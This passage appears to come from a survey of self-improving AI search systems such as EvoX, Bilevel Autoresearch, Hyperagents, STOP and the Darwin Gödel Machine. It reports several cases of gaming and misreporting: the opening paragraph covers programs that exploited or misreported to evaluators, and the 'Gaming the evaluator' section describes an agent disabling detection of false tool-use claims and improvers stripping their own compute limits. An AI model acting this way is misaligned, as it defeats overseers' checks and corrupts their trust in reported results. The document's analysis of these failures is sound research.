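Oved and colleagues also reran the winning programs and found that some had exploited the evaluator. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler appeared five times as good as independent sampling because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. EvoX's winning programs on that task scheduled all 300, but one of its Cloudcast programs misreported costs. Removing that program lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. EvoX rates its search strategies by the same scores, so it would rate a strategy highly for producing programs that exploit the evaluator.

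### What EvoX adapts to and what stays fixed

EvoX adapts mainly to the stage of a run. When progress stalls, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on the current population and the strategies tried so far. EvoX can also adapt to the kind of problem, because GPT-5 reads the task description. But every run starts with an empty record of strategies, so EvoX cannot apply what worked on one packing problem to the next. SATzilla and Auto-sklearn 2.0 do learn from earlier problems, but they don't change strategy in response to progress during a run.

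The useful changes differed between tasks. Signal processing gained most from mixing programs with different strengths, while the later gains on the Heilbronn problem came mostly from local refinement. In a circle-packing run, structural changes led to programs that adjusted all the circles together, whereas earlier programs had moved them one at a time.

About 93 percent of the total gain in that circle-packing run came under the initial random strategy, before EvoX had written any new strategies. The remaining 7 percent still mattered because it raised the score from about 0.95 to slightly above the previous record. The last two strategies added almost nothing.

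EvoX belongs at step 4 of the five-step scale because people wrote its outer loop. It cannot change the window, the stagnation threshold, the scoring formula, the validity check or the three types of operator. For example, it cannot correct the formula's dependence on units, even if this repeatedly leads it to imitate the wrong strategy.

GPT-5 writes the strategies, and its weights and general instructions also stay the same. It can write a better strategy after seeing earlier attempts, but EvoX does not get better at using the information it accumulates within a run. Finding a better filter or packing program does not change this, because those programs are not used to write strategies.

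### SeaEvo: keeping a record of ideas

A system can also redirect a search without rewriting its selection rule. Luo and colleagues designed SeaEvo as an addition to systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It stores a written description of the idea behind each program. They call these descriptions "strategies", but each one describes how a program solves its task, such as "sort the jobs by size first", not how to search for programs.

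The underlying system still chooses the parent. SeaEvo groups the stored descriptions into five clusters by meaning and picks two examples, one from the parent's cluster and one from another. When the evaluator reports results on separate test cases, SeaEvo prefers examples that succeed where the parent fails. The language model receives only the examples' descriptions and scores, not their code. It must diagnose the parent's weakness and state a new idea before writing the program.

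Every ten generations, a language model also reviews all the descriptions and scores. It lists which ideas are working, which have stopped improving and which the search has not explored enough. SeaEvo adds this advice to later prompts. For one-fifth of candidates, it uses only the original system's method, in case the advice is wrong.

In one PRISM run, the score had been stuck near 26 for about 60 generations. The programs moved or swapped one AI model at a time, which failed when every processor was nearly full. The review recommended removing several models from the busiest processors at once, then placing them again. At generation 64, a program based on this idea scored 78. Later candidates fell back to about 26, so the search could not reliably reproduce the result even with the right idea.

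That run has a large effect on the headline figures. SeaEvo improved ShinkaEvolve's average scores on four systems tasks by 32 percent, but that figure includes three PRISM runs that averaged 43.6 with a standard deviation of 29.8. Three further runs averaged 33.0, and using those instead would reduce the overall improvement to about 22 percent.

The periodic review seems to be the most useful part. Luo and colleagues tested it without the other components, again with three runs per version. It accounted for nearly all of SeaEvo's improvement on transaction scheduling and about half on circle packing.

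The review influences what kind of change the language model tries next, so it affects the search strategy in a broad sense. But people wrote the procedure that produces the advice, and that procedure doesn't change during the run. SeaEvo could in principle work alongside EvoX, with EvoX rewriting the rule for choosing parents and SeaEvo tracking which ideas the search has exhausted.

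## Bilevel Autoresearch: tuning a search compared with rewriting it

EvoX can replace its rule for choosing parents, but not the loop that applies the rule. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) lets a language model edit the code of the loop itself. It also tests a version that can only tune the search, to compare tuning with rewriting on the same task. The full system gained about five times as much as the plain loop, but nearly all of this gain came from lowering one setting, and two other runs lowered it without any working new search code.

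### Karpathy's loop

The plain loop is Autoresearch, the greedy hill climber from FML-bench, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes in *autoresearch* (2026). An agent edits a single script that trains a small language model and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and tries another. People write the agent's instructions, and nobody changes the code that prepares the data and computes the score. The agent can run about 100 experiments in a night.

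The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. Fortune (2026) reports that in Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When he applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11 percent faster.

The time limit makes the results depend on the hardware. A faster processor gets through more text in five minutes, so the best settings for one machine may be poor for another. Karpathy warns that scores from different machines are not comparable.

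### Three levels

Qu and Lu built two further levels on top of this loop:

- **Level 1** is the loop itself. The language model proposes new values for some of the script's settings, and the system trains for 300 seconds and keeps or discards the change. The model can't alter the network's depth or width.
- **Level 1.5** is an adjuster that reads the record of proposals and scores after every five iterations. It freezes settings that the model has changed at least three times without success, and adds guidance to the prompt about settings the search has neglected.
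- **Level 2** is a researcher that reads the loop's source code and the record after iterations 10 and 20. In four successive calls, the language model surveys search methods from other fields, picks one that addresses the problem it sees, specifies how to build it, and writes the code. The system then inserts the code into the running loop.

Level 1.5 is at step 2 of the five-step scale because it tunes a search that people wrote. Level 2 is at step 4 because it writes new search code but cannot change its own procedure. All three levels use the same model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, so the results cannot be due to a stronger model at the top level.

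Level 2 checks only that the new code loads, and the system restores the old version if it doesn't. If Level 2 runs again, it receives the later results, but it has no rule for removing a mechanism that made the search worse. EvoX at least scores each strategy by the progress made under it.

### The four-group experiment

Qu and Lu tested four combinations of levels, with three runs of 30 iterations for each. Every run began from the same training script. The table shows how far the best score fell below the starting score.

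| Group | Levels | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| B | 1 and 1.5 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| C | 1, 1.5 and 2 | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |
| D | 1 and 2 | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |

The three runs in Group A were almost identical. The model first tried a larger batch size, which failed. It then reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which lowered the score by about 0.008, and restricted every layer to nearby text, which lowered it by another 0.002. After that it mostly repeated these two changes, failing up to 22 times in a row.

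Language-model agents often get stuck like this. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study described by Turing Post, examined 1,338 attempts by agents to improve other models through further training. The agents raised average benchmark scores from 10.4 to 23.0 percent, but tried a different training approach in only about 2 percent of cases. Giving them memory and feedback from earlier attempts raised their scores but did not make them more likely to change approach.

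In Group B, the adjuster made the search more varied. It froze the two settings that had stopped helping and directed the model towards several learning rates, but the model found no improvement there.

### What the outer loop wrote

In the first run of Group C, Level 2 wrote a tabu list, a standard way to stop a search from repeating itself. An entry stays on the list for five iterations by default, and the code blocks any proposal with a setting too close to a listed value. For example, if the model has just tried doubling the batch size, it has to propose something else.

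In the second run, Level 2 wrote a bandit rule for choosing which setting to change next. This run gained only 0.011, no more than the best run of the plain loop.

In the third run, Level 2 first wrote a statistical model of the scores, but the system removed this code because it needed a library that the machine lacked. The second attempt produced "orthogonal exploration", which makes the search vary different settings instead of returning to the same one. It came after iteration 20, so it could influence only the last ten proposals.

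These methods are all familiar, and the prompt suggested fields to look in, including combinatorial optimisation and Bayesian optimisation. As with EvoX, a system choosing from a menu of known methods might have done as well. Still, Level 2 showed that a language model can diagnose a stuck search from its record and write code that addresses the problem, without being told which method to use. Five of the six pieces of code it wrote in Group C loaded, though two of the five were only supporting code.

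### One setting behind the fivefold gain

Both successful runs in Group C reduced the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. They lowered it from the script's default of 2¹⁹ (524,288) tokens to 2¹⁷ or 2¹⁸. At 2¹⁷, the model can make roughly four times as many updates in the same 300 seconds. The default suited the H100, the more powerful processor that Karpathy used, but Qu and Lu ran their experiments on an RTX 5090. Karpathy's instructions already advise people with much smaller machines to lower this setting "a lot", though he had machines like laptops in mind.

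Without the smaller batch size, the full system shows no advantage over the plain loop. The one Group C run that did not find the smaller batch size gained 0.011, which is within the range of Group A.

The adjuster had made this discovery harder by freezing the batch size after a larger one failed in Group B, which also ruled out a smaller one. A rule that blocked only further increases would still have allowed the useful decrease. Group B's poor result is therefore evidence against this way of tuning a search, but only weak evidence about tuning in general.

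Group D's results fit least well with the claim that new search code caused the gain. Two of its three runs also found the smaller batch size, but their reports show that the system had not successfully applied or validated the code that Level 2 wrote. In the third run, the new code failed to load and the plain loop gained almost nothing. Qu and Lu acknowledge that Group D can't show that inserted code caused the improvement.

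### How strong is the evidence?

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce the difference between Groups A and C. If the new levels made no difference, any three of the six runs could equally well have been the Group C runs. The gains, in thousandths, were 65, 58 and 11 in Group C and 11, 9 and 8 in Group A. There are 20 ways to choose three of these gains, and only two reach Group C's total of 134, namely 65 and 58 with either of the two 11s. The one-sided probability is therefore 2 in 20, or 0.10.

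With three runs per group, this probability could not have been lower than 1 in 20, even if every Group C run had beaten every Group A run. The fivefold figure fairly describes these six runs, but six runs are too few to estimate the effect reliably.

The case weakens further if Group D's failed code had no effect, because its three runs then count as extra runs of the plain loop. Two of six plain runs would then have found the smaller batch size, compared with two of three runs of the full system. Of the 84 ways to choose three runs from these nine, 34 include at least two of the four that found it, so chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the full system 40 percent of the time. The same test on mean gains gives 10 in 84, or 12 percent.

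The same script also produced starting scores ranging from 1.094 to 1.114, a spread twice Group A's mean gain. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which nine agents worked on a similar task with an H100, reports much less variation between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The agents repeated promising changes with different random seeds before accepting them, whereas Qu and Lu's loop keeps any change that scores better once. Noise could account for some of the small gains in Groups A and B, but probably not for gains of 0.04 or more.

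The comparison also left out the time and model calls used by the outer loop. All groups had 30 iterations, and Level 2 took about three minutes and four model calls each time it ran. Over a run, this adds six minutes to 150 minutes of training, about the length of one more trial. One more trial would hardly have helped Group A after 22 failures in a row. The difference in model calls is larger, because Level 2 adds eight to the 30 that propose changes, and the adjuster adds more.

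The result of a comparison can depend on how much computing each method uses. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a study of systems that automatically rewrite their harness, the code around a language model that controls its tools and memory. The study found that, at equal budgets, these systems did not consistently beat simply using more computing on each answer.

Qu and Lu acknowledge most of the study's limits. They say a reliable estimate would need at least ten runs per group, and that one task on one type of processor cannot show whether the method works elsewhere. They also discarded a preliminary run because a bug had silently replaced every new mechanism with the original code.

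A more direct test would compare the search code before and after rewriting. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. Researchers start the earlier and later versions of an improvement procedure from the same system, with the same budget, and compare what each produces. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 made such a comparison. Qu and Lu instead compared runs in which the loop could change with runs in which it could not. For a swap test, they could start the plain loop and the loop with the tabu list from the original training script and run each ten times. At two and a half hours of training per run, the 20 runs would take about 50 hours on one processor.

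### Stronger tests on the same task

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-group experiment, but others have tested different search strategies on Karpathy's task. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each and ran every method three times. All began at a score of about 0.991. These are some of the average results:

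| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's loop, limited to 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search over the same settings | 0.9873 |
| Karpathy's loop, free to edit the code | 0.9814 |
| The same with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard statistical tuner | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The language model was Qwen3.5-27B unless the table names another. The method in the first row is the closest to Qu and Lu's Group A, and even random search beat it. The language model kept proposing settings within a narrow range, as it had in Group A, whereas random search samples the whole allowed range. Ferreira and colleagues allowed batch sizes from 2¹⁶ to 2²¹ on a logarithmic scale, so 60 percent of random draws fall below the default of 2¹⁹.

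Ordinary tuners also find small batches. Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which combinations of settings tend to work. In one successful trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 133,143, and the language model rounded it to 131,072 (2¹⁷). A system that writes new search code should therefore have to beat standard tuners as well as a loop that repeats itself. Qu and Lu did not include any standard tuners in their comparison.

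Stronger language models reduce the problem. With Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code, Karpathy's loop almost matched TPE. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) used the newer models Opus 5 and GPT-6 on a wider range of research problems, where TPE did much worse than every method based on a language model. A plain sequential search came second overall with both models. A different, more elaborate system came first with each model. A better strategy can therefore still help, but the best one seems to depend on the model.

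The choice of strategy can also matter a lot in a long run. In an example from *Large Discovery Models* (2026), Karpathy's loop levelled off at about 0.9767 after about 255 trials on an H100. A model-based search with the same time per trial reached 0.9342, a 2.4 times larger improvement from the same starting score.

### Adding more levels

If an outer loop can improve an inner one, another loop could in principle improve the outer one. Qu and Lu suggest feeding the mechanisms that Level 2 discovers back into Level 2, but they did not try it.

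*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) adds a level of this kind. One part of the system edits an agent's harness, including its prompt, memory and tools. A scheduler decides how to combine this with other kinds of improvement, and another agent revises the scheduling policy after each round. In *Skill^∞* (2026), an agent follows written instructions for improving other instructions, and also applies them to their own text. The system scores each version of the instructions by the average gain it produces on a set of improvement tasks. Qu and Lu's Level 2 has no such measure of whether a new search method is better.

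Metaⁿ, which Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang published in August 2026, lets the number of levels vary. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), a fixed operation, Ω, reads the code of an existing solver and the record of its attempts, then writes a new layer above it containing strategic advice and a library of helper functions. Ω repeats this on the enlarged system and its results until adding layers no longer improves the validation score. An evolutionary search compares different chains of layers.

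Kim and colleagues report that Metaⁿ had the best results on eight families of benchmarks with two language models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorised skills, it was the only method to score above zero in a comparison that included OpenEvolve and another self-improving agent. When they removed parts of the system, they found that most of the benefit of adding layers came from the information each layer passes to the next. Later layers also took on distinct roles, such as choosing a method for each task or maintaining the library, though no prompt assigned these roles.

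Metaⁿ gives better evidence for stacking levels than Bilevel Autoresearch, because it covers many tasks and tests what the extra layers contribute. But every layer comes from the same operation, Ω, which people wrote and no layer can change. Ω receives more input as the stack grows, so it may write better layers even though Ω itself does not improve. Metaⁿ therefore remains at step 4 however many layers it adds, and its stopping rule assumes that adding layers eventually stops helping.

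## Hyperagents: letting the improving procedure edit itself

A further loop could improve Metaⁿ's fixed operation, Ω, but improving that loop's design would take another loop, and so on without end. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this regress and try to escape it by letting the improving procedure edit itself. In their main test, improvers that had edited themselves on two kinds of task did far better than the original improver on a third, although a formatting problem probably exaggerates the gain.

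Kirsch (2025) explains in *Automating AI Research* that if an evolutionary algorithm decides which self-modifications survive, that algorithm stays fixed, along with any mistakes in its design. Kirsch proposes making the fixed part as simple as possible. Programs modify themselves, and the only outside rule is that those that perform better get more computing time.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) deliberately keeps the top level frozen. One language model plays text-based games through a harness, rewrites the harness, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting it, but cannot edit the code that runs this last step. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four sets of games and not at all on NetHack, which was too hard for the model. These gains are for the whole system compared with its starting harness, so they don't show how much rewriting the strategy helped.

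### The Gödel machine: rewriting only on proof

The idea of a fully self-editing program is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and makes one only after proving that

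expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is.

Leaving the code unchanged means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small gain if waiting would be better. The left-hand side includes the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, because those rewrites also affect future reward. In Schmidhuber's words, all the levels are "collapsed into one", leaving no separate outer loop to improve.

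Some proofs might be easy. For example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will almost certainly save more time than it takes to make. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites have no proof, even with unlimited computing power. In practice the difficulty is much greater. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the language model's training, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

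### STOP: measuring instead of proving

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced proof with measurement. They define an improver as a program I that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, s, L). Their first improver asks the model for several revisions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver gets a score too, which is the average quality of the solutions it produces:

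û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks.

Since an improver is a piece of code with a score, it can take itself as input. Each round computes

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Suppose the first improver's solutions are 50 percent accurate on average. It prompts the model for new versions of the improver's own code and tries each version on the tasks. If the best version's solutions are 55 percent accurate, that version runs the next round.

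Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle about ten-bit strings. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. Over the first few rounds, average scores on unseen puzzles rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so self-editing helped only when the model was good enough at it.

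One of the better improvers also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. Its score rose from 21 to 75 percent on a satisfiability task, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on an assignment problem. The language model saw the improver's code and a general description of its score, but not the tasks, so it couldn't tailor the code to them. The improvers it wrote used familiar search strategies, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

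STOP is at step 5 of the five-step scale because the procedure that writes new strategies can also rewrite itself. But STOP scores an improver by how well it solves tasks, and a high score may not mean that it is good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse between rounds.

### The Darwin and Huxley machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine narrows this gap by using a coding agent. Changing the agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at changing itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple agent and ran this loop 80 times:

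1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Give a language model the parent's test logs and ask it to propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because its ideas may prove useful later. The best agents raised the score from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and better handling of long inputs. The system did worse when the original agent made every change or when each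 new agent replaced the last.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rule for choosing parent agents and the prompt used to request an improvement, and the agents cannot edit either. The system therefore controls only part of its search strategy.

The highest-scoring agent is also not always the best parent, because a strong agent can have weak descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues published later in 2025, evaluates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, "clade-level metaproductivity", as a way to approximate the Gödel machine.

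The system estimates the measure by pooling test results across the clade. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 16, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 33 and 36. A's clade has succeeded in 66 of 180 attempts, or 37 percent, and B's in 93, or 52 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. The Gödel machine similarly judges a rewrite by everything that follows from it, but it uses a proof instead of past results. A new agent has no descendants, so at first the system can use only that agent's own results.

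### Two agents in one program

Programming skill may help an agent rewrite itself, but skill at reviewing papers probably won't. To extend self-improvement beyond coding, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combined two agents in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. The improving agent, or meta agent, can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. Its initial instruction is only to modify any part of the code, and it also receives the earlier results and the number of rounds left.

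The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. In the version of the paper from November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list what a hyperagent can and cannot change. The table compares this with the earlier systems:

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software, given a proof | Its basic hardware, and its goal unless the old goal favours a change |
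| STOP | The improver | The language model, the tasks and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | The language model, the prompt that asks for improvements, the choice of parents and the tests |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | The task agent and the improving agent | The language model, the choice of parents and the tests |

In the main experiment, hyperagents worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds. One was paper review. The other was to write reward functions, which tell a simulated four-legged robot what to aim for as it learns to move. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times, and these are the median test scores:

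| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with prompts that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improving agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did better than the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but not significantly. The more important result is that hyperagents did not need people to adapt their prompts.

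The scores of zero for paper review are misleading because the initial agent didn't give its decisions in the required format, so the evaluator marked them all wrong regardless of their content. The robot task is better evidence. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward. In the test, they had to make it raise its body as high as possible, and hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made it jump instead of just standing tall.

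The improving agents added tools for their own use, including a record of scores and a memory for conclusions. In one run, the agent recorded in its memory that version 55 had reviewed papers with 63 percent accuracy but was too harsh, while version 66 had accepted 94 percent of papers and its accuracy had dropped to 52 percent. The agent then wrote explicit grounds for rejection. Some improving agents also worked out on their own that they should vary their strategy with the number of rounds left, making ambitious changes early and small refinements later.

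### Testing the improver on a new task

A hyperagent could score well because its task agent is good or because its improving agent is good. To measure the improving agent separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define imp@k, short for "improvement at k". They freeze the improving agent and let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting point. They then choose the best one by its validation score and calculate

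imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent.

The experiment used k = 50 and a task that none of the hyperagents had seen: grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The task agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs, they picked one hyperagent to transfer. They chose the one whose descendants had improved on it most, multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation it took. For example, suppose an agent scores 0.40, its child 0.50 and its grandchild 0.60. The gains of 0.10 and 0.20 count as 0.060 and 0.072, and their average is 0.066. (The real selection considered only agents with at least three descendants.)

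They then transferred the whole hyperagent or just one of its two parts, with the original version filling in for anything left out:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in the five runs, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Just the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Just the improving agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
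| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improving agent. All five runs with a transferred improving agent and the original task agent beat all five runs with both original agents. If the improving agents were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 252 times.

This is close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend, which Bilevel Autoresearch did not include. The old and new improvers started with the same task agent and had the same number of rounds, but they may have used different amounts of compute, since an evolved improver can call the language model more often within a round.

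It is harder to say how much better the new improvers were. The original task agent scored 0.0 in grading because of its output format, as it had in paper review. The first improvement was to produce grades in a format the evaluator could read, which would let the language model's existing ability affect the score. One run with the original improver reached 0.56, so even a weak improver can sometimes achieve most of the 0.630 gain. Some of that gain must come from learning the format, and the experiment cannot separate this from better grading.

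Another experiment avoided the problem by starting with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people. After 200 rounds with a transferred improver, the grader's test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, its accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are far smaller than 0.630, though a good grader is also harder to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no matching run with the original improver, which might have done equally well from this starting point.

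### Do the gains compound?

The transfer test shows that an improver can get better at improving task agents. For gains to compound, a better improver must also produce later improvements faster, including improvements to itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting hyperagents continue to edit themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Those that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (95 percent interval 0.550 to 0.720), and those that started from the original reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

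Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think this supports the possibility of compounding, since gains are harder to make at higher scores. But a simple head start would explain the result at least as well. After 50 rounds with a frozen improver, the score was 0.630 with transfer and 0.0 without it. The original hyperagent almost caught up when it could edit itself for 200 rounds. Compounding would normally widen an early lead, unless both groups were approaching the same ceiling.

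Progress in all the Hyperagents experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the paper states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Testing also limits how much time a better improver can save, because the amount of testing falls only if the improver needs fewer rounds. In a typical run of 100 rounds, the language models processed about 84 million tokens, 51 million of them to test new agents.

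### Letting the system choose its own parents

In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for choosing parents. It gives each agent in the archive a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − m))) × 1 / (1 + children)

where m is the average of the three highest scores. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 0.6 and has four children, another scores 0.5 and has one child, and the third scores 0.4 and has none. Their weights are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.27, so their chances of becoming the next parent are 22, 38 and 40 percent. The weakest agent is the most likely choice because the system has not tried building on it yet.

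In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. The newest agent chose the parents for each round. Within a few rounds, every run had produced a rule similar to UCB1, but using the number of children where UCB1 uses the number of trials. Some later versions also detected stagnation and explored more when scores stopped varying.

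The median test score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the self-written rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The system controlled both parts of its search strategy here, the choice of parent and the kind of change, and it probably did somewhat worse than with a fixed rule for parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the self-written rules became too complicated. Also, a bad choice of parent shows up only in the scores of later agents, so a single run provides little evidence about whether a new rule is better.

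### Gaming the evaluator

A system that edits itself to raise its score may do so in ways nobody intended, as when EURISKO's heuristic H59 claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. "Darwin Gödel Machine" reports this problem in an attempt to use the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tools that they had not run. One version achieved a high score by disabling the detection of these false claims, without fixing the underlying fault.

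Something similar happened with STOP. Zelikman and colleagues first put the compute limits in the improver's own prompt. After later versions of the improver removed them, the team moved the limits to the description of the scoring function, which STOP does not rewrite.

Hyperagents cannot edit the evaluator or see the test tasks, and they run in a restricted environment without general internet access. These restrictions prevent direct tampering, but a program can exploit a weakness in an evaluator without editing it, as AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler did. Separate tests and human checks are therefore still necessary.

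### Failures that persist after detection

Even when an evaluator reports results truthfully, a system may keep using an unsafe program. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that need permission for certain actions. Suppose an agent checks for permission before every action. To save money, a new version stores the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes every test until the service introduces a rule that lets someone else withdraw permission without changing the token. The new version then keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original still behaves correctly.

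In one experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote such agents using search components from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. A new permission rule took effect after eight rounds. In 22 of the 48 runs, the system was still selecting an unsafe program at round 100. The archive contained a correct program in all 22, but scores from before the rule change ranked the unsafe one higher.

All 22 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues updated the stored scores, the main tests found no unsafe programs still in use. Separate tests that combined events in new ways still found 3 unsafe programs after 60 rounds, compared with 25 when the scores were out of date.

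The choice of which programs to recheck also mattered. In a related experiment with 72 runs, rechecking only the programs used as parents did not reduce the number of unsafe programs in use. Rechecking programs before use removed all the failures that the main tests could detect, even when some parents were unsafe.

Failures can also persist because many systems, like Autoresearch, keep the current program when they reject every new one. This is sensible only if the current program is sound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two language models the same 42 failed programs to repair, with two attempts at each. Both attempts failed in 6 cases with one model and 8 with the other. In these 14 cases, keeping the current program always left it unsafe, whereas going back to the original always gave a safe one.

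The choice of parent also affected safety. In a test with three other models, six rounds of editing the failed programs left 14 of 42 unsafe. Editing the original program instead left only one unsafe, although the advantage varied between models. After a safety failure, an older version may therefore be a better starting point than the latest or best-scoring one, which a search would usually build on.

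Self-improvement still helped with these precautions in place. In the largest experiment, systems that fully tested every new version ended with correct programs and cut the cost of running the service by more than 43 percent on average, not counting the cost of the tests. However, the experiments used small tasks, reliable tests, and correct starting programs, and real services may have none of these.

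### Should a system be able to edit its evaluator?

The Gödel machine may change its own goal only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old goal. Systems that rely on measurement instead of proof have no comparable protection. If a new evaluator judges the change that introduced it, an easier test looks like an improvement. Using the old evaluator to judge the change makes it a fixed top level, so the regress stops there. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the evaluator out of the system's reach for safety, to prevent gaming, and to keep separate runs comparable.

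The drawback is that the system cannot correct a poor evaluator. In paper review, hyperagents earn points for agreeing with past decisions, so they learn to reproduce any biases in those decisions. They also cannot write harder tests once they have mastered the existing ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be why progress levelled off, and they propose letting future systems adapt both.

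An evaluator that the system cannot edit also needs people to maintain it. In the permission experiments, outdated scores kept unsafe programs in use even though nothing had tampered with the evaluator. People have to notice that conditions have changed, update the tests and rescore the archive, which becomes harder if the system changes faster than they can review it.

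## AIDE²: an AI research agent rewritten over eight days

A system has more trouble gaming an evaluator if it cannot see the scores that decide which rewrites are kept. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system built this way at Weco AI, the company behind the tree-searching agent AIDE. AIDE² spent eight days rewriting a simple version of AIDE, and the final version matched or beat the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. But when an improved agent was given the job of rewriting, it did that job no better than the engineers' agent.

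### Two loops and two sets of scores

In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model. It makes a change, runs the code, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The budget covers both the language model and the computing needed to run the code. The agent then submits one solution, and AIDE² scores it on private data. An agent's grade is the average private score over all T tasks:

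g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here r₁ is the private score of agent a's solution to the first task, and so on. In practice, AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the results. Every agent has the same budget, so a higher grade must come from using the money better.

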